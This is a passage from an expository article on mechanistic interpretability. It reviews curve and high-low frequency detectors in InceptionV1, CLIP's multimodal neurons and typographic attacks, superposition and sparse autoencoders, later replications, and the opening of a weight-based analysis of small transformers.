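where T replaces a neuron with its rotated counterpart, and the grid of weights rotates as well. The connection between two neurons depends on the angle between their orientations rather than on the orientations themselves. This saves a great deal of work, because a researcher who understands one curve detector largely understands the other nine.

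Convolution gives each neuron identical copies at every position, but InceptionV1 learned its rotated copies during training. Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which they forced half the neurons to come in sixteen rotated versions. It classified images very badly, but it learned counterparts of several families in InceptionV1, including curve detectors and detectors for parted fur. They regard this as a successful prediction. Rotated copies were built into that network, so the informative result is that it learned curve detectors. The evidence from InceptionV1 itself is partly illustrative, because they chose to display four curve detectors, a quarter turn apart, whose weights were especially clean.

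*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar circuit in a transformer trained on images, so convolutional networks are not the only ones that assemble curves from lines.

### Rebuilding the neurons by hand

The study's strictest test was to build curve detectors from the explanation alone. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, calls the result a clean-room reimplementation, a software term for rewriting a program without copying its code. He wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with the curve detectors in the last. Cammarata later extended the work.

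The program followed the stages described above, from edges to lines and early curves, then to full curves, with positive weights along the tangent at each stage. It could be short partly because one rule, applied at different rotations, can generate a whole family of neurons. *200 COP in MI*, Nanda's collection of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, puts the team's reverse-engineered circuit at around 50,000 parameters.

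Cammarata and colleagues then showed the same drawn curves to the natural and hand-coded neurons, and found that the hand-coded neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Nanda adds that the team "(mostly)" recovered InceptionV1's original performance when they inserted the hand-coded neurons into it, though he doesn't give a figure. But the hand-coded neurons were less tolerant of changes in colour and texture, and Nanda lists adding colour among the problems left to solve.

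This is much stronger evidence than a plausible reading of a few weights. It shows that the proposed method can detect curves, and that a network can respond roughly correctly to simple drawings without the small weights nobody had explained. But two networks can give similar outputs by different means, so the match does not prove that InceptionV1 uses exactly this method. The unexplained weights may also matter in photographs, where curves come with shadows, textures and clutter. Nanda suggested testing the proposed circuit with causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research that replaces a network's activations in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right. He expected the method to be hard to adapt to images, because researchers cannot control the contents of an image as precisely as those of a sentence.

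### What the team could not explain

The ten neurons cover some orientations better than others. A plot of their responses in every direction has two large gaps on one side and smaller ones on the other. The team noted that "double curve" detectors in the same layer, which respond to curves at two orientations, help fill the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later used a sparse autoencoder to find features at missing orientations. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the separate detectors as slices of a single continuous representation of orientation.

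The neurons also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team called this combing and had several possible explanations:

- Many real curves have such lines, for example wheels with spokes and clock faces with marks around the rim.
- Combing may allow curve detectors to help in recognising fur.
- Perpendicular lines may provide a stronger contrast with the curve than a plain background does.
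- It may be a side effect of a convenient way to wire the circuit. Edge detectors in the second layer receive inhibition from perpendicular lines, so a later neuron may respond to such lines as an indirect way of checking that the curve stands out from a repeating texture.

The team did not favour any of these explanations for combing. They saw it in many other networks, including some trained on photographs of places, and found weak evidence of something similar in a neuron from a macaque's visual cortex. Combing also caused unwanted perpendicular lines to appear along the edges when they used the curve neurons to trace outlines in photographs.

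A more serious weakness is that barely perceptible changes in the orientation or curvature of a drawn curve could move the neurons' activation by several standard deviations. The team varied only those two properties, and they expected that someone who could alter every pixel would find worse failures. So these neurons detect curves in typical images, but an adversary could probably construct exceptions.

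In the next layer, deciding what a neuron detects takes judgement. Neuron 4a:406 at first looked like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responded, for no obvious reason, at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, and the team concluded that it was better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it, and its ten neurons are only about a thousandth of those in InceptionV1, a small network even then. They say that most of this effort went into detail and that they had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance. A feature visualisation and a page of dataset examples take seconds to view. This quick look is enough only for neurons whose main function is easy to see, and polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings,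 often need more work.

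## What else did the image network contain, and why do some neurons resist reading?

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes a family of neurons that nobody had predicted. This matters because a sceptic could suspect that researchers understand only the neurons they already expected to find, such as curve detectors, which anyone designing a vision system might think of including. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the layer before the one containing the ten curve detectors, fire when one side of a small region has fine, busy texture and the other side is smooth or blurred. Frequency here means how rapidly brightness changes across the image, so fur has a high frequency and a clear sky a low one.

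In photographs, these neurons often fired for a sharp object against an out-of-focus background, such as the head feathers of a hummingbird. They also fired where the brushed metal of a music player met its shiny screen, and for the text of a watermark. They therefore detect a change of texture, which often, but not always, marks the edge of an object.

A neuron could come to prefer one orientation by combining earlier neurons that already detect texture boundaries at some angle, or by taking input from two detectors with no preferred angle, arranged side by side. The weights mostly supported the second explanation. The strongest inputs to all fifteen neurons came from the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones, and only the layout of the weights differed from neuron to neuron.

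Suppose that fine texture has a weight of 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and smooth texture has the opposite weights. Feathers on the left and sky on the right give 1 + 1 = 2. Feathers on both sides give 1 − 1 = 0, and sky on both sides also gives 0. Sky on the left and feathers on the right give −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Rotating the layout of the weights produces a detector for another orientation.

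Schubert and colleagues also found that, of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to this family, eight detect some kind of boundary. One responds to vertical boundaries whichever side has the finer texture, and also uses edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. The team found similar detectors in several other image networks, and Olah and colleagues mention neuroscientists who thought they might exist in animals too.

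### Dog heads that face left or right

For a feature more complex than high-low frequency detectors, Olah and colleagues chose a neuron that responds to dog heads at any angle, and traced its circuit back over four layers. The network detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, rather than by looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The pathways inhibit each other at each of three layers, and then a final set of neurons takes input from both. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

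A simplified version needs only two numbers, the evidence l for a left-facing head and r for a right-facing one:

L = ReLU(l − r), R = ReLU(r − l), D = L + R

If one of l and r is 1 and the other is 0, D is 1. If both are 1, each pathway silences the other and D is 0. This is the logical operation XOR (one or the other but not both), and Olah and colleagues say the real circuit has some XOR-like properties. Its inhibition is less balanced, and some signals from eyes and fur reach the final neurons without going through either pathway.

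The positions of the weights also fit this interpretation. Neurons that detect a head together with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. At the final step, the regions that excite the neuron extend from the centre in different directions for the two cases, so the snouts end up at the same point. This evidence is detailed, but most of it comes from inspecting weights and images rather than editing the circuit.

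### Neurons that respond to a concept

CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in January 2021, learned from images paired with text, and some of its neurons respond to more than appearance. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one that fires for images of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in costume or in a drawing. OpenAI compares it to a human neuron that Quiroga and colleagues had found, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name.

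If a written word activates the same neurons as the thing it names, misleading text should be able to fool the model. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read. He proposed such "typographic attacks" once the team found that CLIP used text to classify images. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Handwriting was enough in some cases. The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a note with that word on it.

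Someone who knew only that CLIP could read might have thought of these attacks without studying its neurons. But one neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and when the researchers put dollar signs on a picture of a poodle, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. This shared finance neuron explains the mistake, which reading alone would not, since dollar signs do not spell "piggy bank".

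The team could readily interpret most of the neurons it examined, but some concepts CLIP had learned had no neuron of their own. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph showed San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, yet the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They also could not break the concept down into neurons for "California" and "city". They suspected that a direction across many neurons, or some more complicated structure, carried the information.

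### One neuron with several meanings

Unlike the Spider-Man neuron, whose various triggers are connected by one concept, unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 is polysemantic. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produces eyes and whiskers in some images, furry legs in others and gleaming car fronts in others, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting something cats and cars share, such as a pair of round, shiny shapes.

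A neuron like this makes the weights around it hard to interpret. Suppose 4e:55 excites a later neuron with a weight of 0.8. Whenever 4e:55 fires at strength 2, the later neuron receives 1.6 from it, whether the image shows a cat or a car. The weight may exist because cat faces are evidence for something the later neuron detects, in which case other weights have to cancel its unwanted effect on images of cars.

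Each neuron added to a circuit multiplies the ambiguity. If every neuron has five meanings, a weight between two neurons could reflect any of 25 connections between meanings, and a path through three neurons could be read in 125 ways. Researchers can still calculate what the neurons will do without knowing what any one weight is for.

Olah and colleagues found a clue to how such neurons arise when they studied a circuit that detects cars. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally clean car detector. Instead, the car neuron feeds several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. So the network separated cars from dogs in one layer and then mixed them in the next.

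They named the phenomenon superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear at the same place in a photograph, so later layers can usually distinguish which one caused the activity. Suppose the car signal goes to four neurons that each detect a different breed of dog. A beagle excites one of them, and a car excites all four. A later neuron that adds up the four activations, with a bias of −3, would fire for the car but not for the beagle.

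### A small model of superposition

The car circuit suggests superposition but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows every feature that InceptionV1 represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A feature is absent, with a value of 0, with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S is called the sparsity, and features are rarer when it is higher.

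The network has to squeeze these n values into a smaller number m and then recover them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in the m-dimensional space that represents one feature. Multiplying by the transpose Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions for features i and j. Unless it is 0, activity in one feature changes the reading of the other, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

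At most m directions can all be perpendicular to one another. Without the ReLU, storing more than m features never helps, and the model does best when it keeps the m most important ones and drops the rest. The smallest interesting case shows why the ReLU changes this.

### Three features in two dimensions

For three equally important and equally rare features in a plane, Elhage and colleagues give the best arrangement as an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

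W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2), W₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is cos 120° = −½, so WᵀW has 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else. The table below shows the results for a few inputs with the bias set to 0. The last column shows the error of a network that gives the first two features perpendicular directions and drops the third.

| Features present | WᵀWx | After the ReLU | Squared error | Error if the third is dropped |
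|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Third only | (−½, −½, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| First and second | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) | ½ | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |

When one feature is present, it adds interference of −½ to the reading of each of the other two. The ReLU replaces both negative numbers with 0, so the network recovers the input perfectly. Without the ReLU, the squared error would be ¼ + ¼ = ½. When two features are present, each reduces the other's reading by half, and the ReLU cannot correct this because the reduced readings are still positive. When all three are present, their directions cancel and every reading is 0.

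The triangle is better than dropping the third feature when features rarely occur together. If each is present one time in ten, independently of the others, exactly two occur together with probability 0.027 and all three with probability 0.001. The triangle's average error is then 0.027 × ½ + 0.001 × 3 = 0.0165, compared with 0.1 for dropping the third feature. If each is present half the time, the triangle's average error is 0.5625, slightly worse than the 0.5 from dropping a feature.

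### What the experiments showed

The trained networks' behavior fit this reasoning. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions. With no sparsity, it stored only the five most important features. As features became rarer, it began to store more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so that their interference was negative. The change from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition, or from superposition to a dimension of its own, seemed abrupt.

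When many features were equally important, the networks arranged the feature directions in regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and their dot product is about 0.31, so some of the interference is positive and passes through the ReLU. The networks learned a small negative bias that pushes this interference below zero, and slightly longer feature vectors to make up for the bias also reducing the real signal.

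This first model has no ReLU in the middle, so there is no reason for features to line up with individual neurons there. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU, features did line up. Common features each got their own neuron, while very rare ones shared neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the same network contained both pure and polysemantic neurons. This could explain why InceptionV1 has both clean curve detectors and polysemantic units like 4e:55.

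They also tested whether a network can calculate with features in superposition, by training 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 numbers. The obvious method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two neurons per number, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 numbers. When the inputs were sparse enough, the network approximated the absolute values of more than 20. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. In a real network, such a neuron would seem to respond to a single feature if someone viewed only the images that excite it most, and its other features would appear at weaker activations.

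Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results, and the Redwood team found that the amount of superposition depends on the activation function. The results show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that superposition produced 4e:55, because the artificial data was designed to have rare, separate features. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition probably occurs in real networks, but were much less sure about the geometry.

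### How sparse autoencoders try to undo it

If superposition does explain polysemantic neurons, researchers could try to train networks that avoid it, which Elhage and colleagues expected to cost a good deal of performance. Or they could leave the network alone and work out the feature directions afterwards. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used to look for the missing curve detectors, attempt the second. An autoencoder turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list z, and then rebuilds an approximate copy ĥ from it:

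z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the learned directions, and z states how much of each is present. The function f, often a ReLU, sets most of the entries of z to 0. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activations, and the second penalises using many directions at once. λ sets the balance between them.

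In the triangle example, an input with only the second feature produces h = (−½, √3/2). An autoencoder whose directions were left, right, up and down would need ½ of "left" and 0.87 of "up" to copy this exactly, for a penalty of 1.37λ. An autoencoder with the three true directions would need only the second direction, for a penalty of λ. The penalty therefore pushes training towards the directions that the network used, provided the features are rare.

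Sparse autoencoders became popular after 2023. In May 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread using them to find many interpretable features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, some apparently relevant to safety. But interpretable features are not necessarily the ones a network uses, and since 2025 several groups have questioned whether sparse autoencoders find the features that the network uses.

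Some of the doubts are practical. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes, a much simpler method, at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple alternatives gave similar results for tasks such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but did not rule out other uses.

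More fundamentally, the standard tests may not distinguish a good autoencoder from a bad one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations by packing 3,200 known features, some common but most rare, into 100 dimensions. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, yet three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The best recovered 43%, nearly all common ones. Missing rare features is a particular problem for safety, because the dangerous behaviour may be rare.

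Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. The result doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, since the restricted versions still learned a good deal.

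Even a correct list of features would not make every circuit readable. Features that share neurons also share weights, so some of the apparent connections between them are side effects of that sharing. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to understanding circuits in general, rather than on one input at a time. Work on the method still continues, and Kevin Der and colleagues describe it as valuable in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

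Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now argues that the field was wrong to blame superposition for the hard-to-read neurons in InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata attributes the difficulty to design flaws that overloaded the network's later layers and to weak tools that made those layers look more chaotic than they were. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the network's size or training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost zero to between 99 and 100%. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for neurons in language models.

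Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Clean neurons in a redesigned network are only indirect evidence about 4e:55 in the original, and the toy models still show that superposition can occur. But if the result holds for other networks, researchers may be able to read many neurons without first training a second network to untangle them.

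## Have the vision findings held up?

Most follow-up work on the early vision studies has concerned curve detectors. Two later studies re-examined InceptionV1 with newer methods, and a third looked for curve detectors in transformers. Researchers have also found something like high-low frequency detectors in mice. Circuits deeper in InceptionV1, such as the one for dog heads, have received much less attention.

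### The same network, with a sparse autoencoder

For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network. The autoencoder for mixed3b, the layer with the ten curve neurons, had eight features for every neuron it was trained on. Gorton then repeated one of the original tests by drawing curves of many orientations and radii and recording how strongly each feature responded.

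Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations that the ten neurons don't cover. InceptionV1 therefore represents at least some of the missing orientations, but in combinations of neurons, so searching one neuron at a time would not find them.

Gorton also examined a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties for using many features at once. As the penalty rose, the strongest activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion but doesn't show which penalty gives the right description of the network.

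The study is only partly independent, since Gorton worked at another company, Cellware Labs, but thanked Olah for discussions and feedback. Gorton calls it a very early report and presents selected examples rather than a systematic count. The tests with drawn curves make the main result more convincing than a typical autoencoder finding, because they don't rely on how interpretable the features look.

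The autoencoder for mixed3b also covered only part of the layer. InceptionV1 splits its later layers into parallel branches with different convolution sizes, and Gorton used the 5×5 branch. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on the whole layer, even the feature most concentrated in one branch had about a fifth of its positive weight in the others. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so using only one branch probably affected them less than other features.

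Gorton also found that the version of InceptionV1 in Lucent, a library for the PyTorch software framework, differs slightly from the TensorFlow version used in the early work. The differences are in local response normalisation, a step that scales each activation according to the activity of nearby neurons, and they "significantly modify model behavior". Gorton corrected them and submitted the fix to Lucent. Because the uncorrected version is a somewhat different network, failing to find a published neuron in it would be weak evidence against the original finding.

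### Ten detectors or one continuous feature?

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Thomas Fel and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, argue that both the neurons and Gorton's features are parts of a larger structure. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction, so a feature can vary only in strength. Orientation is circular, and representing a position on a circle takes at least two numbers, so the autoencoder has to use many features, each covering a narrow range of orientations.

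Fel and colleagues instead give each feature a block of directions. The copy of the activations becomes

ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

where D₁ is the first block's set of directions and z₁ is a short list of numbers, one for each of them. Only a few blocks may be active at once, but an active block can use all its directions freely. The overall size of z₁ measures how strongly the feature is present, and the balance among its numbers specifies which version of the feature it is.

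When they applied this method to InceptionV1, a single block with 16 directions responded to drawn curves at every orientation. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activations traced a closed loop, which they broke down into waves:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (a_k cos kθ + b_k sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here θ is the curve's orientation, m₀ is the average, and k is the number of times a wave repeats in one full turn. The first wave accounted for 59% of the variance, the second for 18% and the third for 12%, or 89% in total. The second wave is the same for an arch and a bowl because it repeats every 180 degrees.

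An invented neuron shows how a continuous loop can produce narrow detectors. Suppose its activation is

r(θ) = ReLU(½ cos θ + ¼ cos 2θ + ¼ cos 3θ)

where θ is now the angle between the curve and the neuron's preferred orientation.

| Angle from preferred orientation | First wave alone, ReLU(cos θ) | All three waves, r(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0 |
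| 90° | 0 | 0 |

The extra waves make the response narrower. Other neurons could combine the same waves with different starting angles, and together the neurons would look like a family of separate detectors.

Any response around a circle can be written as a sum of waves, so the second and third waves could have been artefacts of the method. Fel and colleagues tested this by giving the same block an artificial input that contained only the first wave, plus random noise as strong as everything else in the real signal. The second and third waves then accounted for 0.04% of the variance each. This is good evidence that the extra structure comes from InceptionV1, but it does not show that later layers use the loop as a single unit.

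Cammarata and colleagues correctly reported which curves each neuron fires for, but the neuron no longer looks like the natural unit of description. If orientation is continuous in the network, the number of curve detectors depends on how one divides up orientation, and the gaps are orientations to which no single neuron responds strongly. The result may also explain why some families of curve neurons in InceptionV1 repeat after a half turn. Fel and colleagues suggest that these neurons draw on the second wave.

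This study is less independent than Gorton's, because Cammarata co-wrote it. The researchers also chose curves to test their new method because they already knew roughly what it should find. The result is compatible with Cammarata's separate argument that well-designed networks have clean neurons, because a neuron that fires for arches is easy to interpret even if it covers only one part of a continuous feature.

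### Curves in vision transformers

A South Korean group ran a more independent test in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They trained sparse autoencoders on three transformers: ViT, which learned from labelled photographs; CLIP, from images paired with text; and DINOv2, from images alone. They examined and labelled 200 features in each layer they studied, about 6,600 in total.

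Some of the features looked like curve detectors. To test them, the group drew curves at different angles and recorded each feature's strongest response at each angle. In ViT's second layer, every curve detector responded to a particular range of angles, and together they covered the full circle. This reproduces an important property of InceptionV1's curve detectors in a very different kind of network. However, the test took the strongest response over all positions and curvatures, so it shows which angles can excite a feature but not how consistently they do.

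The group also traced which earlier features contributed to a detector for the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in ViT's first layer fed a line detector in the next, which contributed to a simple curve detector and then to the more complex one. The group found examples in DINOv2 and CLIP of lines at different angles combining into curves, but the tuning curves it reports are for ViT.

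These circuits broadly match InceptionV1's. They cannot show whether the weights follow the shape of the curve, because the group averaged each feature over all positions in the image. The group also estimated how strongly one feature affects another without working out what the attention heads and MLPs between the two do.

The study's faithfulness scores are high, at 94.1% for ViT, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. But these scores are for circuits that predict the class of an image, averaged over 1,500 photographs and a range of circuit sizes, and they don't measure the faithfulness of the curve circuits specifically.

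### High-low frequency detectors in networks and mice

The original team did some of the work of checking other networks for high-low frequency detectors. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues report finding them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also analysed the weights in AlexNet and two other networks, and in each the detectors combined the same two kinds of input as in InceptionV1, in nearly mirror-image arrangements.

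This comes close to the test of universality that *Zoom In* called for. But it covers only one step between layers, and the people who proposed the feature also judged whether other networks contained it.

The evidence from animals comes from an independent team. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the first area of the cortex that processes vision. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses, then used it to generate 20 images for each neuron that should all excite that neuron strongly but look as different from one another as possible.

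The next day they showed these images to the same neurons in the same mice. On average, the neurons responded 75% as strongly as they did to the single image predicted to excite them most. The network had predicted 85%, so its predictions of what excites the neurons were largely right.

In one region, many of the neurons responded only to a particular pattern, while in an adjoining region they responded to almost any piece of a certain texture. In about 77% of neurons, the texture region was tuned to finer detail than the pattern region.

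Ding and colleagues also took bird outlines from photographs and filled the bird and the background with stripes of different widths and angles. According to the predictive network, 99.1% of the mouse neurons would respond most to an image that contained a boundary. For 39.2% of them, only the width of the stripes changed across the best boundary, and for another 38.3%, both width and angle changed. By contrast, 83.3% of simulated simple cells, a classical model of neurons that detect edges, responded most to uniform stripes.

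Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors. The result supports the neuroscientists' suggestion that Olah and colleagues passed on in 2020, and it comes from a search that did not assume which features the neurons would respond to.

The study by Ding and colleagues has several weaknesses as a test of universality. They did not compare the mouse neurons directly with those in InceptionV1 by showing both the same images. They ran the experiment with stripes only on the predictive network, which is itself a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. Nobody has shown that the artificial detectors, like the mouse neurons, tolerate shifts in one region but not the other.

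Ding and colleagues also used a map of the connections between mouse neurons, covering 706 connected pairs. They found that neurons tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the neurons that sent them signals. They did not test whether the boundary neurons combine inputs for fine and coarse textures, as the artificial detectors do. The result supports the claim that similar features form in different visual systems, but provides little evidence that the circuits behind them are similar.

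### How reliable are the pictures?

Feature visualisation and dataset examples supplied most of the labels in the early vision work, so a problem with either would affect many claims. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed how to build a network whose feature visualisations are completely misleading. Because feature visualisations look quite unlike photographs, a few added units can detect which kind of image the network is processing and switch a neuron's response accordingly. The visualisation then shows whatever the builder wants, while the neuron behaves normally on photographs.

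There is no reason to think ordinary training would create such a trap. But Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues also found that unmodified networks process feature visualisations very differently from photographs. The visualisations show something that makes a neuron fire, but it may not be what makes the neuron fire in normal use.

Dataset examples avoid this problem but can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied Google's language model BERT. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share a simple concept, but the top sentences from another collection of text could suggest a completely different one. Gorton cites this work as a reason to look at examples from ten levels of activation rather than just the highest. The original curve study also sampled the whole range. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026)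 adds that some neurons may have no well-defined function, in which case any description based on their top images would be wrong.

One way to test feature visualisations is to see whether people can use them to predict what a neuron will do. Borowski and colleagues found that people can, though ordinary photographs helped them more. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran a similar test on nine image models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and some seemed harder. The early studies may therefore have started with a network that was unusually easy to interpret.

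In other studies, raters judge only how clear the images look. The South Korean group had 16 non-specialists rate neurons and autoencoder features without knowing which were which, and the features scored higher in every layer. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used the AI model GPT-5.4 to rate artificial images for 100 neurons and 100 autoencoder features on a scale from 1 to 4. The neurons averaged 2.24, substantially less than the features. Such ratings are weaker evidence than a prediction test, because a set of images can share an obvious theme and still give a false impression of what the neuron does.

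How much these problems matter for a particular claim depends on what other evidence there was.

| Original claim | Evidence besides feature visualisations and dataset examples |
|---|---|
| Ten neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves | Drawn curves, rotated photographs, weights and a version built by hand |
| Fifteen neurons detect changes from fine to coarse texture | Artificial textures and weights |
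| Some neurons in CLIP respond to a concept in both pictures and text | Successful attacks with misleading text |
| InceptionV1 combines left- and right-facing dog heads | Weights |
| Neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars | None |
| Four image networks contain curve detectors | None in *Zoom In* |

The evidence from weights partly depends on the pictures, because researchers labelled the neurons in the dog-head circuit using feature visualisations and dataset examples. The same is true of the curve circuit, but the drawn curves provide a check on that result.

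### The dog-head circuit

Nobody seems to have published either a replication of the dog-head circuit or the weight-editing test that Olah and colleagues left for a later article. The closest thing to a re-test is *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), which reports features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b, a middle layer. These features support the claim that InceptionV1 represents the two directions separately, but they don't establish that the two pathways inhibit each other or that a later neuron combines them.

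*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) found that another network, ResNet18, combines two versions of a feature in a simpler way. ResNet18 consists of blocks that add their input to their output, like the layers of a transformer. In two of these blocks, about 18% of the neurons seemed to detect the same feature at two sizes. The block's input contained a response to the smaller version, the block's processing produced a response to the larger one, and the sum responded to both.

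To test whether the network uses these neurons, Longon replaced their activations with averages and measured the network's accuracy on enlarged photographs. Relative to the loss on normal photographs, accuracy fell more than when Longon did the same to randomly chosen neurons. The effect was small but appeared at every degree of enlargement. However, Longon had selected the neurons using only their responses to feature visualisations, and left a test with natural images to future work.

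## How can a small language model be read from its weights?

Elhage and colleagues read a small language model by multiplying its weight matrices together until each product ran from input tokens to output scores. The meaning of tokens is already known, so an entry in such a product can be read directly, for example as how much an earlier "keep" raises the score of "mind". They started from tokens because the residual stream of a language model has no neurons to label, whereas researchers reading the weights around a curve detector could first find out what the neurons at either end responded to.

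### The simplified models

The team applied this method to transformers with zero, one and two layers. Most had 12 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and none had MLP layers. Leaving out the MLPs was a drastic simplification, but the team had made little progress in understanding MLP neurons, and attention heads posed new problems that were easier to study in isolation. A transformer without MLPs is also almost entirely linear, so its matrices can be multiplied together with very little loss. MLP layers would prevent this because each of their neurons applies a nonlinear function.

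The equations also make minor simplifications to biases and layer normalisation. A bias is equivalent to a weight from an extra input that always equals 1, so the equations can omit it. Layer normalisation, the rescaling before each layer, subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their spread and applies some learned weights. Every step except the division is fixed and can be combined with the next matrix. The division scales the whole vector by one number, so the proportions among its parts stay the same. But each layer divides by a different number, which makes it hard to compare contributions that pass through different layers.

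The models also added information about position only when computing where to attend. Position could therefore affect which tokens a head attended to, but not what it copied from them.

### One head, two matrices

Programmers usually join the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by a large matrix W_O. Cutting W_O into one block per head gives the same answer:

W_O [r¹, r², …] = W_O¹r¹ + W_O²r² + …

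This is why the outputs of the heads simply add up.

Let xⱼ be the vector in the stream at position j. A head turns it into a value, W_V xⱼ, mixes the values from different positions according to its attention shares A_ij, and multiplies the mixture by its block of W_O. The head's output at position i is

hᵢ = W_O (Σⱼ A_ij W_V xⱼ) = Σⱼ A_ij (W_O W_V) xⱼ

W_O and W_V occur only as a product, so one matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, describes everything the head copies. The shares depend on a query, W_Q xᵢ, from the current position and a key, W_K xⱼ, from each position it can attend to. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and a softmax, the same step that turns logits into probabilities, turns the scores into shares:

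A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

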